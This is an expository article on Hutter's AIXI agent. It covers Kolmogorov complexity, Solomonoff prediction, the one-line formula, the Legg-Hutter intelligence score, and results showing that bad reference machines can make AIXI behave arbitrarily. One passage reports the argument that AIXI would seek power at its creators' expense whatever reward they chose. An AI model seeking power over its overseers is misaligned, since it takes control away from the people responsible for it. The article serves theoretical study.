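# AIXI: a one-line definition of maximal intelligence and what its computable approximations can do

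## Programs, description length and the agent setting

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal decision-making agent, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published in 2000. This agent earns the most reward on average over every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. The definition fits on one line, but no computer program can carry it out. Hutter offers it as a gold standard for practical AI programs to approximate, and several researchers have built simplified versions that can run.

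AIXI combines two older theories. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff worked out how to predict data without knowing what produces them. Richard Bellman's decision theory, from the 1950s, specifies how an agent should act when it knows its environment. Solomonoff's theory measures simplicity by the length of computer programs, and most of AIXI's strengths and weaknesses come from that choice.

### Universal machines and shortest programs

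A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is a minimal model of a computer. It has a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules that makes it do one particular job. A universal Turing machine takes a description of another machine and an input for that machine, then does whatever the other machine would have done. It is an interpreter, much as a Python interpreter takes the text of a program and runs it. There are infinitely many universal machines, because there are infinitely many ways to write a table of rules as a string of bits. A theory's reference machine is the universal machine on which it measures program lengths.

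The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine print x and stop. A string of a million zeros can be produced by a program that prints 0 a million times, which takes a few dozen characters in most programming languages. For a string recording a million coin tosses, the shortest program is almost certainly a print command containing very close to a million bits of data.

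*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) makes "almost certainly" exact with a counting argument. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−c) programs shorter than n−c bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2^c has a program more than c bits shorter than itself. For c = 20, that is less than one string in a million.

The measure applies to environments as well as strings. The complexity of an environment is the length of the shortest program that simulates it or, if the environment involves chance, computes its probabilities.

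### Changing the machine

K depends on the reference machine, since a task that is short to state in one language may be long in another. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two reference machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c.$$

The proof is an interpreter. Take the shortest program for x on V and put in front of it a program for U that interprets V. The pair is now a program for x on U, so K on U exceeds K on V by at most the length of the interpreter, and the same argument works in the other direction. The interpreter does not depend on x, which is why the difference is a constant. (The theorem covers machines that accept another machine's program unchanged behind a fixed prefix. As Bédard notes, some universal machines demand a more wasteful encoding and fall outside it.)

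Kolmogorov expected in 1965 that the constant in the invariance theorem would be hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, for reasonable machines, as *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) recounts. The theorem doesn't guarantee this. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to alter an ordinary universal machine so that one very short input makes it print a long string of your choice. Everything else works as before, so the machine is still universal. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) note in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that for any string, some universal machine gives it a complexity of 1. The theorem still holds, because an interpreter for the altered machine has to contain the long string, which makes the constant correspondingly large.

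Rathmanner and Hutter call unnatural machines a "philosophical nuisance" and would admit only natural ones, meaning machines that have a short interpreter on some machine that everyone has agreed on. They concede that no such agreement exists, and that choosing the most natural machine as the standard of naturalness is circular. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to avoid this circularity. Unnatural computers ought to be hard for other computers to emulate, so Müller let universal machines emulate one another at random and looked for a stationary distribution, but none exists over the set of all machines. Müller argues that any other attempt would fail for the same reason. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, calls identifying natural machines the most important open problem on the prediction side of the theory, and probably the hardest.

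The constant is negligible for long strings. But an agent has to act from its first step, when it has only a few bits of data, and even a thousand-bit constant is much larger than that.

### Solomonoff prediction

Suppose bits arrive one at a time and the task is to give a probability for the next one. Solomonoff's recipe is to run every possible program on the reference machine and discard those whose output disagrees with the data so far. Each survivor gets a weight of 2 to the minus its length. The survivors then vote: the probability that the next bit is 1 is the share of the weight that belongs to programs that print 1 next. In symbols, the total weight behind a string x is

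$$M(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p)=x*} 2^{-\text{length}(p)},$$

where the sum runs over programs p whose output begins with x, leaving out copies that merely add idle bits at the end. The predicted probability of a next bit b is M(xb) divided by M(x).

Each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight, but only a mismatch with the data rules a program out. Suppose only two programs still fit the data, one of 20 bits that prints 0 next and one of 25 bits that prints 1. Their weights are in the ratio 32 to 1, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of about 97%. If the next bit is 1, the shorter program is ruled out and the predictor relies on the longer one.

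The weight 2^(−length) is also the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit, so M(x) is the probability that the reference machine, running on random input, prints something that starts with x. For the weights to behave like probabilities, they must add up to no more than 1. This requires that each program's bits show where it ends, so that no complete program is the beginning of another. Solomonoff's first version lacked this condition and, as Bédard shows, its sums were infinite. Leonid Levin and Gregory Chaitin added the condition in the 1970s.

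Every program in the sum is deterministic, but the method can still predict random processes, because a biased coin is equivalent to a weighted mixture of deterministic sequences. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that averaging over a class that includes all computable probability distributions, with weight 2^(−K(ν)) for each distribution ν, gives the same predictor up to a constant factor. Such weights are called a universal prior, and the averaged predictor is called a universal mixture.

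What makes the recipe remarkable is a bound that Solomonoff proved in 1978. Let μ be the true distribution behind the data, unknown to the predictor but computable. Then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_{b}\big(M(b \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(b \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \le K(\mu)\ln 2 + O(1).$$

The left side is the expected squared gap between the predicted and true probabilities at step t, given the earlier data x_{<t}, summed over infinitely many steps. The right side is a finite number, about 0.69 times the complexity of the environment, plus a constant that does not depend on the environment.

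The reason is easiest to see when a deterministic program of K bits generates the data. That program never drops out, so the total weight of the surviving programs never falls below 2^(−K). Each time a bit arrives, this weight is multiplied by the probability p that the predictor gave that bit. The weight starts at no more than 1, so the product of these factors over the whole infinite run is at least 2^(−K). Taking logarithms, the sum of −ln p over all steps is at most K ln 2. The squared error (1−p)² never exceeds −ln p, so its sum has the same limit.

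If the shortest program for the environment has 1,000 bits, the total is at most 693, leaving the constant aside. For binary data, the predictor's probabilities will then be off by 0.1 or more on at most about 35,000 steps on average, out of infinitely many. That is a strong guarantee for a method that assumes only that some program could generate the data's probabilities.

The total error bound barely constrains when the errors occur. An environment may run simply for a million steps and then change, in which case K(μ) includes the bits that describe the change, and the predictor can make errors then. The bound can also be far too loose. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of an image that takes about a million bits to describe and is repeated forever. The total bound allows on the order of a million errors. But after the image has appeared once, a second bound, based on the complexity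 of the environment given the data so far, limits the remaining errors to a small constant.

### The agent loop

In the prediction setting described so far, the guess has no effect on the next bit, whereas an agent's actions affect what it sees next. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes this interaction as a repeating cycle. At each step the agent outputs an action, and the environment returns a percept made up of an observation and a numerical reward. In chess, the action is a move, the observation is the board after the opponent's reply, and the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment.

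A few terms describe the cycle:

- The **history** is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far.
- A **policy** is a rule that gives an action for every possible history.
- The **environment** is whatever answers the actions. The theory models it as a program, or as a probability distribution over the next percept given the history and the latest action.
- The **value** of a policy in an environment is the reward that the policy can expect to collect there from now on.
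- The **horizon** is the number of future steps that count towards the value.

The environment may respond to anything in the history, however old. Many methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward, assume that a compact current state contains everything relevant. The AIXI setting does not assume this, and no history occurs twice in it.

The sum of rewards over an endless future may be infinite, and an agent can't choose between policies by comparing two infinite sums. The agent can instead add up rewards only to a fixed horizon, or discount them by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k for some γ below 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, dividing the discounted sum by the sum of the discount weights keeps the value between 0 and 1.

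If the agent knows the environment, the best policy is easy to find in principle. The agent looks ahead through every sequence of actions and percepts up to the horizon and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Hutter says this part is unremarkable. AIXI does the same calculation with a universal mixture in place of the unknown environment.

Solomonoff's guarantee does not carry over to an acting agent, because the complexity of the environment alone gives no useful limit on the reward the agent will lose. Two small examples from Hutter show why. In the first, there are two possible environments. In one, choosing action 0 on the first step leads to a reward of 1 forever and choosing action 1 leads to a reward of 0 forever; in the other, the rewards are swapped. Both are about as simple as an environment can be, but whichever action a policy picks first, it gets nothing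 in one of them, and no later learning helps. In the second example, a single action out of a great many earns reward, like a correct password, and the agent can only try them in turn. A 20-bit password takes little more than 20 bits to describe, but finding it can require around a million wrong guesses.

### What no program can compute

The first step of Solomonoff's recipe is to run every program, but some programs run forever without printing another bit, and no general method can tell which. This is the halting problem. Suppose a program H could decide, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. Then one could write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D then does the opposite, looping forever if the program would stop and stopping if it would not. Given its own text, D would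 stop if and only if it looped forever. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

A quantity is computable if some program can output it to any required precision and then stop. Semicomputability is a weaker condition. A quantity is semicomputable if some program can output a rising series of estimates that converges to it, but the program need not show how close each estimate is. Bédard gives the example of the halting probability, which is the chance that a program made of coin flips eventually stops. To estimate it, one can run all programs in parallel and, whenever a program of length ℓ stops, add 2^(−ℓ) to a running total. The total converges to the halting probability, but one can't tell how close it is because any program still running might stop later. M(x) is semicomputable in the same way.

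K, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string, can be approximated from above. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes a search through all programs in parallel that finds successively shorter programs for the string. The length of each one is an upper bound on K, but it remains unknown whether the latest is the shortest.

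No program can compute K exactly. If one did, a short search program could use it to go through the whole numbers in order and print the first whose complexity is above a million bits. The search program would need the program for K, a few instructions, and about 40 bits to write down "one million". Together these take far less than a million bits (if they don't, a larger threshold will work). The search program would then be shorter than a million bits and print a number whose shortest program is longer than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

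A number can have a short definition even if every program that prints it is very long. "The smallest number with complexity above a million bits" takes one line and defines exactly one number, but every program that prints that number is more than a million bits long.

AIXI can be defined in one line, but no program of any length can compute it. Hutter ranks policies by their expected reward under the universal mixture, and AIXI ranks first because it is defined as the policy that maximises that reward. In Hutter's view, this definition settles the conceptual problems of AI and leaves "only" the computational ones. AIXI therefore raises the question of whether such a short definition provides any ability itself, or whether the ability has to come from everything the definition leaves out.

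## The AIXI formula, term by term

The definition dates from April 2000, when Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, introduced it under the name AIξ. The Greek letter ξ, or "xi", stands for the universal mixture, hence AIXI. After a decade of papers and a 2005 book, Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wrote the whole agent on one line:

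$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big(r_k + \cdots + r_m\big) \sum_{q \,:\, U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m) \,=\, o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards. The present step is k, and m is the last step whose reward counts. U is the reference machine, q is a program for it, and ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. Everything numbered below k has already happened, and everything from k to m is a possible future. Hutter warns readers not to expect to grasp the full meaning of the formula from such a compact line. It is easier to follow from right to left.

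### Which programs still fit

Each program q simulates one possible environment. It reads the agent's actions and prints percepts, and it must print each percept before reading the next action, so no percept can depend on an action the agent hasn't taken yet.

The condition under the last sum requires q to print exactly the percepts the agent received before step k, given the actions the agent took, and the imagined percepts from step k on, given the imagined actions.

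This is Solomonoff's method with the agent's actions added as input. The weight of a possible future is the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) over the programs that print it. Hutter credits Epicurus with the rule of keeping every hypothesis that fits, and Ockham with the preference for simple ones. Dividing by the combined weight of all programs that fit the past would turn the weights into probabilities. Hutter leaves the division out because it would scale every action's value by the same number and so wouldn't change which action has the highest value.

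### Looking ahead

The bracket adds up the rewards along one imagined future. To its left, sums over percepts alternate with maxima over actions. The agent controls its actions but not its percepts, so the calculation takes the best action and a weighted average over percepts. It runs backward from step m to step k, like planning ahead in backgammon, where moves alternate with dice rolls.

The maximum over the next action sits inside the sum over the current percept, so the agent can plan to do one thing if a reward arrives and another if it doesn't. The leftmost "arg max" returns the best current action instead of its value. The agent takes that action, receives a real percept, discards the rest of the plan and repeats the calculation with a history one step longer.

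The sum over programs does the learning, and the alternating sums and maxima do the planning. Hutter calls learning and planning AIXI's two key elements. AIXI has no separate rule for updating beliefs or for deciding when to explore. An imagined percept can rule out programs just as a real one can, so the look-ahead already accounts for what the agent would learn from an action. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that this differs from rewarding an agent for novelty. AIXI explores only where it expects the information to lead to more reward, and stops once it is sure enough.

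### One decision by hand

Suppose that only three programs fit the history so far, one of 3 bits and two of 5 bits. (Real programs are far longer, and infinitely many fit.) The agent can choose L or R. Under the 3-bit program, L always earns a reward of 1 and R always earns 0. Under both 5-bit programs, L always earns 0 and R always earns 1. The weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/32, which add up to 6/32, so the programs' shares of the total are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6.

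| Action | 3-bit program (share 4/6) | First 5-bit program (1/6) | Second 5-bit program (1/6) | Expected next reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4/6 ≈ 0.67 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/6 ≈ 0.33 |

If only the next reward counts, AIXI picks L. R is the better action under two of the three programs, but two extra bits reduce a program's weight by three-quarters.

If the reward is 0, the 3-bit program is eliminated because it predicted 1, and the two remaining programs now have a share of 1/2 each. L is worth 0 and R is worth 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so AIXI switches to R after a single mistake. It doesn't have to work out which remaining program is right, because R is the better action under both.

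When two steps count and AIXI starts with L, there is a 4/6 chance that it earns 1, learns that L is rewarded, and earns another 1. There is a 2/6 chance that it earns 0, learns that R is rewarded, and earns 1 on the second step. Starting with L is therefore worth 4/6 × 2 + 2/6 × 1 ≈ 1.67, and the same calculation for R gives 1.33. A fixed plan of choosing L twice would be worth only 4/6 × 2 ≈ 1.33. AIXI gains the extra third of a point because it can use the first percept to choose its second action.

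Adding a third action, S, shows how AIXI explores. S gives a reward of 0.7 under all three programs. With one step to go, S beats L by 0.70 to 0.67. Raising m by one, with nothing else changed, gives the agent two steps. The agent learns nothing from S, so the best plan that starts with S is worth 1.4, while starting with L is still worth 1.67. AIXI therefore gives up a slightly better immediate reward to find out which program is right.

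### The Legg-Hutter score

Hutter also writes AIXI in an equivalent form that compares whole policies. This form scores each policy by running it against every program that fits the history, multiplying each total reward by the program's weight, and adding up the results. AIXI follows the policy with the largest sum. The sum is defined for every policy, and Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned it into a definition of intelligence.

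They collected informal definitions of intelligence from experts and reduced them to one idea, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The Legg-Hutter score of a policy π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu},$$

where E contains every computable environment whose rewards never add up to more than 1, K(μ) is the complexity of the environment μ, and V is the policy's value there. The cap on total reward replaces a discount. With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent effectively plans about 20 steps ahead, and Legg and Hutter didn't want a definition of intelligence to depend on such a setting. A horizon of five steps is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

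The weights depend on how complex an environment is, not on how hard it is to do well in. An intricate environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does has high complexity, but any policy is optimal in it.

Legg and Hutter rank a few simple agents to show how the score behaves. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, is superb in one fairly complex environment but useless in nearly all others, so they place it below an agent that keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation. The table agent also does poorly in some environments. In one example, a playground slide, an agent gets a small reward for every step it rests at the bottom. Climbing gives no reward at first, but sliding down then gives 16 times the resting reward. An agent that looks two steps ahead climbs, but the table agent looks only one step ahead,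 so it rests except when it happens to try a random action.

These rankings rest on argument rather than measurement, because the score contains K, which nobody can compute. Legg and Hutter accept this and compare their definition to that of a random sequence as one that no program can compress. In practice, a statistician can check a sequence for only a finite number of patterns, but defining randomness by those checks would be worse, because someone could build a regular sequence that passes them all.

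AIXI has the highest possible score because it is defined to maximise this average, as long as the score and the agent use the same reference machine and count future rewards in the same way. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the score is derived from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built to reflect AIXI's equations. AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence that it is intelligent. The case for its intelligence depends on whether average reward over all computable environments, weighted this way, is a good account of intelligence.

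### What Hutter claimed at the start

The original abstract promises strong arguments that the model is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". Four claims stand behind that phrase:

- No policy earns a higher average reward over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior.
- No policy does at least as well as AIXI in every computable environment and strictly better in at least one, a property known as Pareto optimality.
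- Along the path of actions that AIXI actually takes, its predictions converge to the true probabilities.
- No other program learns significantly faster, counting in steps of interaction.

The claim about learning speed was an expectation, based on an analogy with Solomonoff prediction. Hutter labels it that way and offers no proof.

AIXI is Pareto optimal because it has the highest average. If another policy did at least as well in every environment and better in one, its average would be higher, because every environment has a positive weight. But the condition is weak. In the two-step example with L and R, AIXI collects 2 in the 3-bit environment and 1 in each 5-bit environment. A policy that starts with R and then adapts collects 1 in the 3-bit environment and 2 in each of the others. Neither policy does at least as well as the other in every environment, so both are Pareto optimal. Hutter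 treats Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an optimal agent, and later work showed that it excludes even less than this example suggests.

The claim about prediction extends Solomonoff's bound on total error to agents. Hutter's *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000) explains that this holds only for the actions the agent takes. If AIXI never tries R, it may stay badly wrong about R forever, because no percept will correct it. But AIXI must compare L with R to choose well, so accurate predictions along one path don't guarantee that it will come to act like an agent that knows its environment.

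Legg and Hutter also write that AIXI converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent can. Hutter's own account is more careful. He proves that if some policy eventually performs as well as possible in a limited class of environments, then an agent whose mixture covers exactly that class will too, so each class has its own agent. No single agent, including AIXI, can do this across all computable environments, as Hutter showed with a pair of environments whose rewards are swapped.

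### AIXI as an upper bound

Researchers still use AIXI to mark the upper end of machine intelligence. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, treat machine intelligence as a continuum measured by the Legg-Hutter score. Human-level systems come first, then superintelligent ones, which the group expects to outperform large groups of human experts at virtually everything. Real systems can approach AIXI but never reach it. Genewein and colleagues use it to reason about limits, such as how little data any agent could learn from.

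They explain that AIXI earns the highest average reward under its prior, not the highest reward in each environment. On a particular benchmark, a specialised method such as training a large transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models) may do better. AIXI is guaranteed to overtake it eventually as the set of tasks broadens, provided both have seen the same training data. They add that the fair comparison is with a training method, not a trained model, since AIXI starts with only its prior.

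Because nobody can compute the bound, nobody can use it to measure how far below it an existing system is. Genewein and colleagues compare AIXI theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately yield a design for a modern combustion engine. They also concede that the theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI.

### In what sense AIXI is short

Legg and Hutter list descriptions of AIXI that run to 2, 12, 60 and 300 pages, but the equation fits on one line. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a "clean and nearly parameter-free description of general intelligence".

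All of these are definition lengths. A definition length is the length of a mathematical statement that picks out an object, while a program length is the length of a program that computes it. The smallest number with complexity above a million bits has a short definition and a long program. AIXI's definition is also short, and with a rule for ties (Hutter suggests taking the first in dictionary order) it picks out a single policy. But no program computes that policy, so it has no finite K and isn't simple by the measure AIXI applies to environments.

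Hutter's claim that AIXI "formally" solves the AI problem is about the length of the definition. In the April 2000 paper, a formal solution means a rigorous mathematical definition that specifies the solution uniquely. By December, Hutter had added that some algorithm always converges to the correct answer for these problems, although it might never indicate that it has reached that answer.

For any finite set of histories, some program prints AIXI's action for each one, because the program can simply contain a table of those actions. But AIXI's definition isn't enough, in general, to work out the table's entries, and no single program can produce AIXI's action for every history.

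### What the line leaves open

The formula picks out a policy only after someone chooses a reference machine. Hutter discusses this choice in his December 2000 paper, under the heading "(Non)parameters", and says that the agent depends only slightly on the machine. But a small difference between machines can matter, as the example with L and R shows. Suppose the 3-bit program needs 6 bits on another machine, while the other two still need 5. The shares become 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5, so R is now worth 0.8 and L 0.2, and AIXI makes the opposite first choice. A three-bit difference is enough to reverse the choice here, and Kolmogorov expected the constants separating program lengths on reasonable machines to run to hundreds of bits.

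*Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) tries to justify the definition from more basic requirements on an agent's behaviour. The agent must predict by choosing programs, and its choices must be consistent with one another, as sensible bets are. It must start out indifferent between programs of equal length, and it may not change its choice of program if a new observation is consistent with that program's output. Together these requirements lead to Solomonoff prediction, and extended versions lead to AIXI.

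Someone still has to choose the machine from outside the theory, because the probabilities given by the principle of indifference depend on how the options are encoded. They illustrate this with a box that contains an apple, an orange or a carrot. If the first bit of the code separates fruit from vegetables, the carrot gets a probability of 1/2 and each fruit gets 1/4. If each object has its own letter, all three get 1/3.

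The horizon m is also left open, and Hutter calls it the only significant arbitrariness in the model. One option is a fixed number that is huge but simple to describe, such as 2^(2^16) steps. Another is a discount under which an agent of age k looks about k steps ahead, as people seem to do. An infinite horizon, though it looks cleaner, can make the agent put off reward forever. In one of Hutter's examples, s days of work in a row entitle the agent to s² days of holiday, and only holidays earn reward. The best plan over 110 days is to work for 10 and rest for 100, and over 10,100 days it is to work for 100 and rest for 10,000. The longer the agent's life, the later the holiday begins, so an agent that lives forever works forever and earns nothing. Alternating two days of work with four days off would earn reward two-thirds of the time. This mistake isn't peculiar to AIXI, since even an agent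 that knows the environment perfectly makes it.

The reward in the equation comes from outside the agent as part of the percept, and the equation doesn't specify who sends it or why. Hutter assumed in 2003 that people would eventually be the environment the agent communicates with, and would use rewards to dictate what is good. But Wyeth and Hutter write that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward the creators chose. Their alternative replaces the reward signal with a utility function, which can assign a value to any history.

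That change requires deciding how to treat programs that fit the history so far and then stop printing. The one-line equation excludes these programs because they never print all the percepts up to step m. Wyeth and Hutter discuss whether to treat the missing weight as a chance that the agent dies or as ignorance about what comes next.

The choice can reverse a decision. In one of their examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction each time. If each reward counts half as much as it would have one step earlier, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth only 2/3. Rescaling the probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1, a common way to deal with the missing weight, removes the risk from the calculation, and always choosing action 2 is then worth 2.

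The one-line formula also doesn't show the work needed to evaluate it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture*, Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu describe Hutter's model as a formal picture of what AI should build, far from a blueprint. Legg and Hutter note that the planning would be infeasible in practice even if K were computable. With only two actions, two possible percepts and a horizon of 20 steps, there are 4^20 possible futures, or about a trillion. A fast computer can list them in a reasonable time, but because of the halting problem, it can't complete the sum over programs for even one of them.

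## How the choice of reference machine can ruin AIXI

A bad reference machine causes a predictor to make only a limited number of extra errors, because Solomonoff's bound on errors depends on K, and the invariance theorem limits how much K can change between machines. The predictor also sees every bit, whatever it guessed, so it can keep learning from the data. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives this convergence as a reply to the worry about the choice of machine, since predictors that start from different machines converge as they see more data.

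An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so if its starting weights make an action look disastrous, it may never try that action and learn that the weights were wrong. Leike and Hutter (2015) used this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* to show that AIXI can have no invariance theorem. On some machines, AIXI does almost as badly as an agent can. This result corrected Hutter's own claim in 2000 that AIXI depends only slightly on the machine.

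### A machine that scrambles actions

In the simpler of the paper's two examples, the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and a lifetime of m steps, after which rewards no longer count. The reference machine is an ordinary universal machine, modified so that every program must begin with a key of m bits. At step k, the modified machine checks bit k of the key. If the bit is 0, the rest of the program receives the agent's action unchanged. If the bit is 1, it receives the opposite action.

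This machine is still universal, because a key made of zeros lets every program run as before. All keys are equally long and so have the same weight, which means that every environment that rewards action 1 at some step has an equally weighted copy that rewards action 0 at that step. The agent can't work out the key as it goes along, because each bit affects the action at only one step and no earlier percept depends on it. Whatever the agent does, the underlying program effectively receives random actions.

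Every policy therefore has the same expected reward over the m steps. Leike and Hutter call the resulting weights the indifference prior. AIXI's behaviour then depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Hutter suggests taking the first action in dictionary order, which would make it choose 0 every time.

The modified machine is easy to recognise because all its programs are longer than m bits. The proof also stops working if the agent lives longer than m steps. Leike and Hutter point out that prediction suffers similarly on such a machine. The limit on errors depends on K, and if K is above m for every sequence, the limit doesn't guarantee that the predictor gets any of the first m bits right.

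### A threat that AIXI never tests

The dogmatic prior does more damage. It affects agents that live forever, and it can make AIXI follow any computable policy π that earns at least a little reward.

To build it, start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ and add one new environment, ν. As long as the agent does what π would do, ν produces percepts with exactly the probabilities that ξ gives them. After the first action that π would not take, ν pays 0 at every step forever, which Leike and Hutter call "hell". The new mixture is

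$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where ε is a small number that the designer picks. Every environment that had a positive weight in ξ still has one in ξ′, though it may be only ε/2 times as large, so ξ′ is a universal mixture too. (The weights may add up to less than 1.) The policy π has to be computable because otherwise ν might not belong among the environments that a universal mixture covers.

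Take ε = 0.01. The two weights are 0.5 and 0.005, so ν has 0.5/0.505, or about 99%, of the total weight, and the ordinary mixture has the remaining 1%. Suppose π has a value of only 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, while under the ordinary mixture some other action leads to the maximum value of 1.

| Choice | Value under ν (share 99.01%) | Value under ξ (share 0.99%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
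| Keep to π | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Take the other action | 0 | 1 | 0.0099 |

AIXI follows π, although the alternative's value is 50 times higher under the ordinary mixture. No deviation is worth more than 0.0099, so AIXI keeps following π as long as π's expected value is above 0.01.

AIXI could test ν by deviating from π once, since any reward afterward would rule ν out. But while AIXI follows π, ν and ξ give each percept the same probability, so nothing it observes can shift the balance between them. After a million steps the shares are still 99% and 1%, and the threat is as strong as it was at the start.

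Leike and Hutter apply this to a prediction task with a reward of 1 for every correct bit. Let π be a policy that gets every third bit right and the others wrong. Over 900 bits it earns 300, while random guessing earns about 450. The policy's value of one-third is far above 0.01, so AIXI copies π and does worse than chance.

AIXI still learns about the sequence in this case. Its predictions converge along the path it takes (on-policy convergence), so it correctly comes to expect a third of the available reward. But it also mistakenly expects that a correct guess in the wrong place would end all reward. It can get stuck in the same way on a slot machine arm that pays a little, or in any loop of states that gives some reward.

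Any agent that averages over environments with traps, not just AIXI, is open to such a threat if its designer can choose the weights freely. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives a version of the proof that attaches a threat to each environment separately, so the mixture doesn't have to be one of the environments.

In a forum discussion of the 2015 result, *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, one commenter imagines an AIXI that outputs only the sentence "I am stupid". Its operators could try to stop it by withholding all reward until the value of repeating the sentence fell below ε. But if ε is small enough, an occasional reward caused by a hardware fault could keep the agent repeating it.

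Another participant objects that the agent is doing the right thing, since anyone who was 99% sure that an act would bring permanent ruin would avoid it, and any intelligent agent has to start from some beliefs. A further comment compares AIXI to people who sensibly never experiment with suicide, or who never break a frightening taboo, which may not be sensible. The reply to the objection is that hell became likely only because someone chose a particular programming language, not because of anything in the world.

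### The Legg-Hutter score depends on the machine

Whoever chooses the machine can thus choose AIXI's behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.99, the steps after the first 459 contribute less than 1% of the total value. There are only finitely many possible histories of that length, so a designer can choose ε small enough that AIXI follows π throughout all of them. AIXI's value then differs from π's by less than 0.01 in every environment. If the agent has a finite lifetime, then for every policy there is a universal prior under which AIXI must follow that policy to the end.

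Leike and Hutter draw three consequences for the Legg-Hutter score.

Some AIXIs score close to the minimum. A very low score is as hard to achieve as a very high one, because replacing each reward r with 1 − r turns an agent that maximises reward into one that minimises it. No program computes the perfect minimiser, but a long enough table of its early actions gives a score arbitrarily close to the minimiser's. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow this table, so that it scores almost as low on the original machine.

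AIXI can also score near zero with an ordinary prior if someone weights the measure against it. Suppose AIXI's first action is L, and 99% of the weight in the score goes to an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever after L and 1 forever after any other first action. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while every policy that starts with another action scores at least 0.99.

Finally, any computable policy, even doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on a suitable reference machine. The same is true of Deep Blue, which Legg and Hutter had ranked below an agent with a simple table of past rewards. Such rankings therefore depend on an unstated assumption about the machine.

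### Every policy is Pareto optimal

One of Hutter's original claims was that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This definition doesn't involve weights. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal if the environments include all computable ones.

Suppose that some policy σ did at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one. Then there must be a first history after which the two policies choose different actions and the choice matters. We can construct an environment that replays the percepts of that history and then checks the agent's next action. If π would take that action, the environment gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and otherwise it gives 0. In this environment π does better than σ, which contradicts the assumption.

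The environment is computable even if π is not, because its program only needs to contain one history and one action. It is also simple enough to appear in much smaller classes, so every policy is Pareto optimal there too. Leike later extended the proof to policies that choose at random.

That leaves the highest average reward, which AIXI earns only under the weights that define it. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard for AI, but only as a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of reference machine.

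### Where the threat fails

AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction on any machine if its horizon is a single step. Leike and Hutter describe such an agent as too hedonistic for a threat of hell to deter it. Once it has learned the sequence, it can predict that π's next guess is wrong and will earn nothing. Under the dogmatic prior, the right guess has only about a 1% chance of earning a reward, but that is still better, so AIXI makes it. The reward it receives rules out ν.

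The other exception is for ergodic Markov decision processes, and it requires the agent's effective horizon to grow over time. In a Markov decision process, the next percept depends only on the current state and action. In an ergodic one, the agent keeps returning to every state whatever it does, so no mistake is permanent. The effective horizon is the number of future steps that carry nearly all the weight in the agent's discounted reward.

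Leike explains that the growing horizon matters because an agent needs a fixed number of steps to explore an ergodic environment to a given level of confidence. If that takes 1,000 steps, exploring uses up half of a 2,000-step horizon but only a thousandth of a million-step horizon. Once the horizon is that long, the agent loses almost nothing by starting over. If the horizon stays bounded, a dogmatic prior can still keep the agent from exploring.

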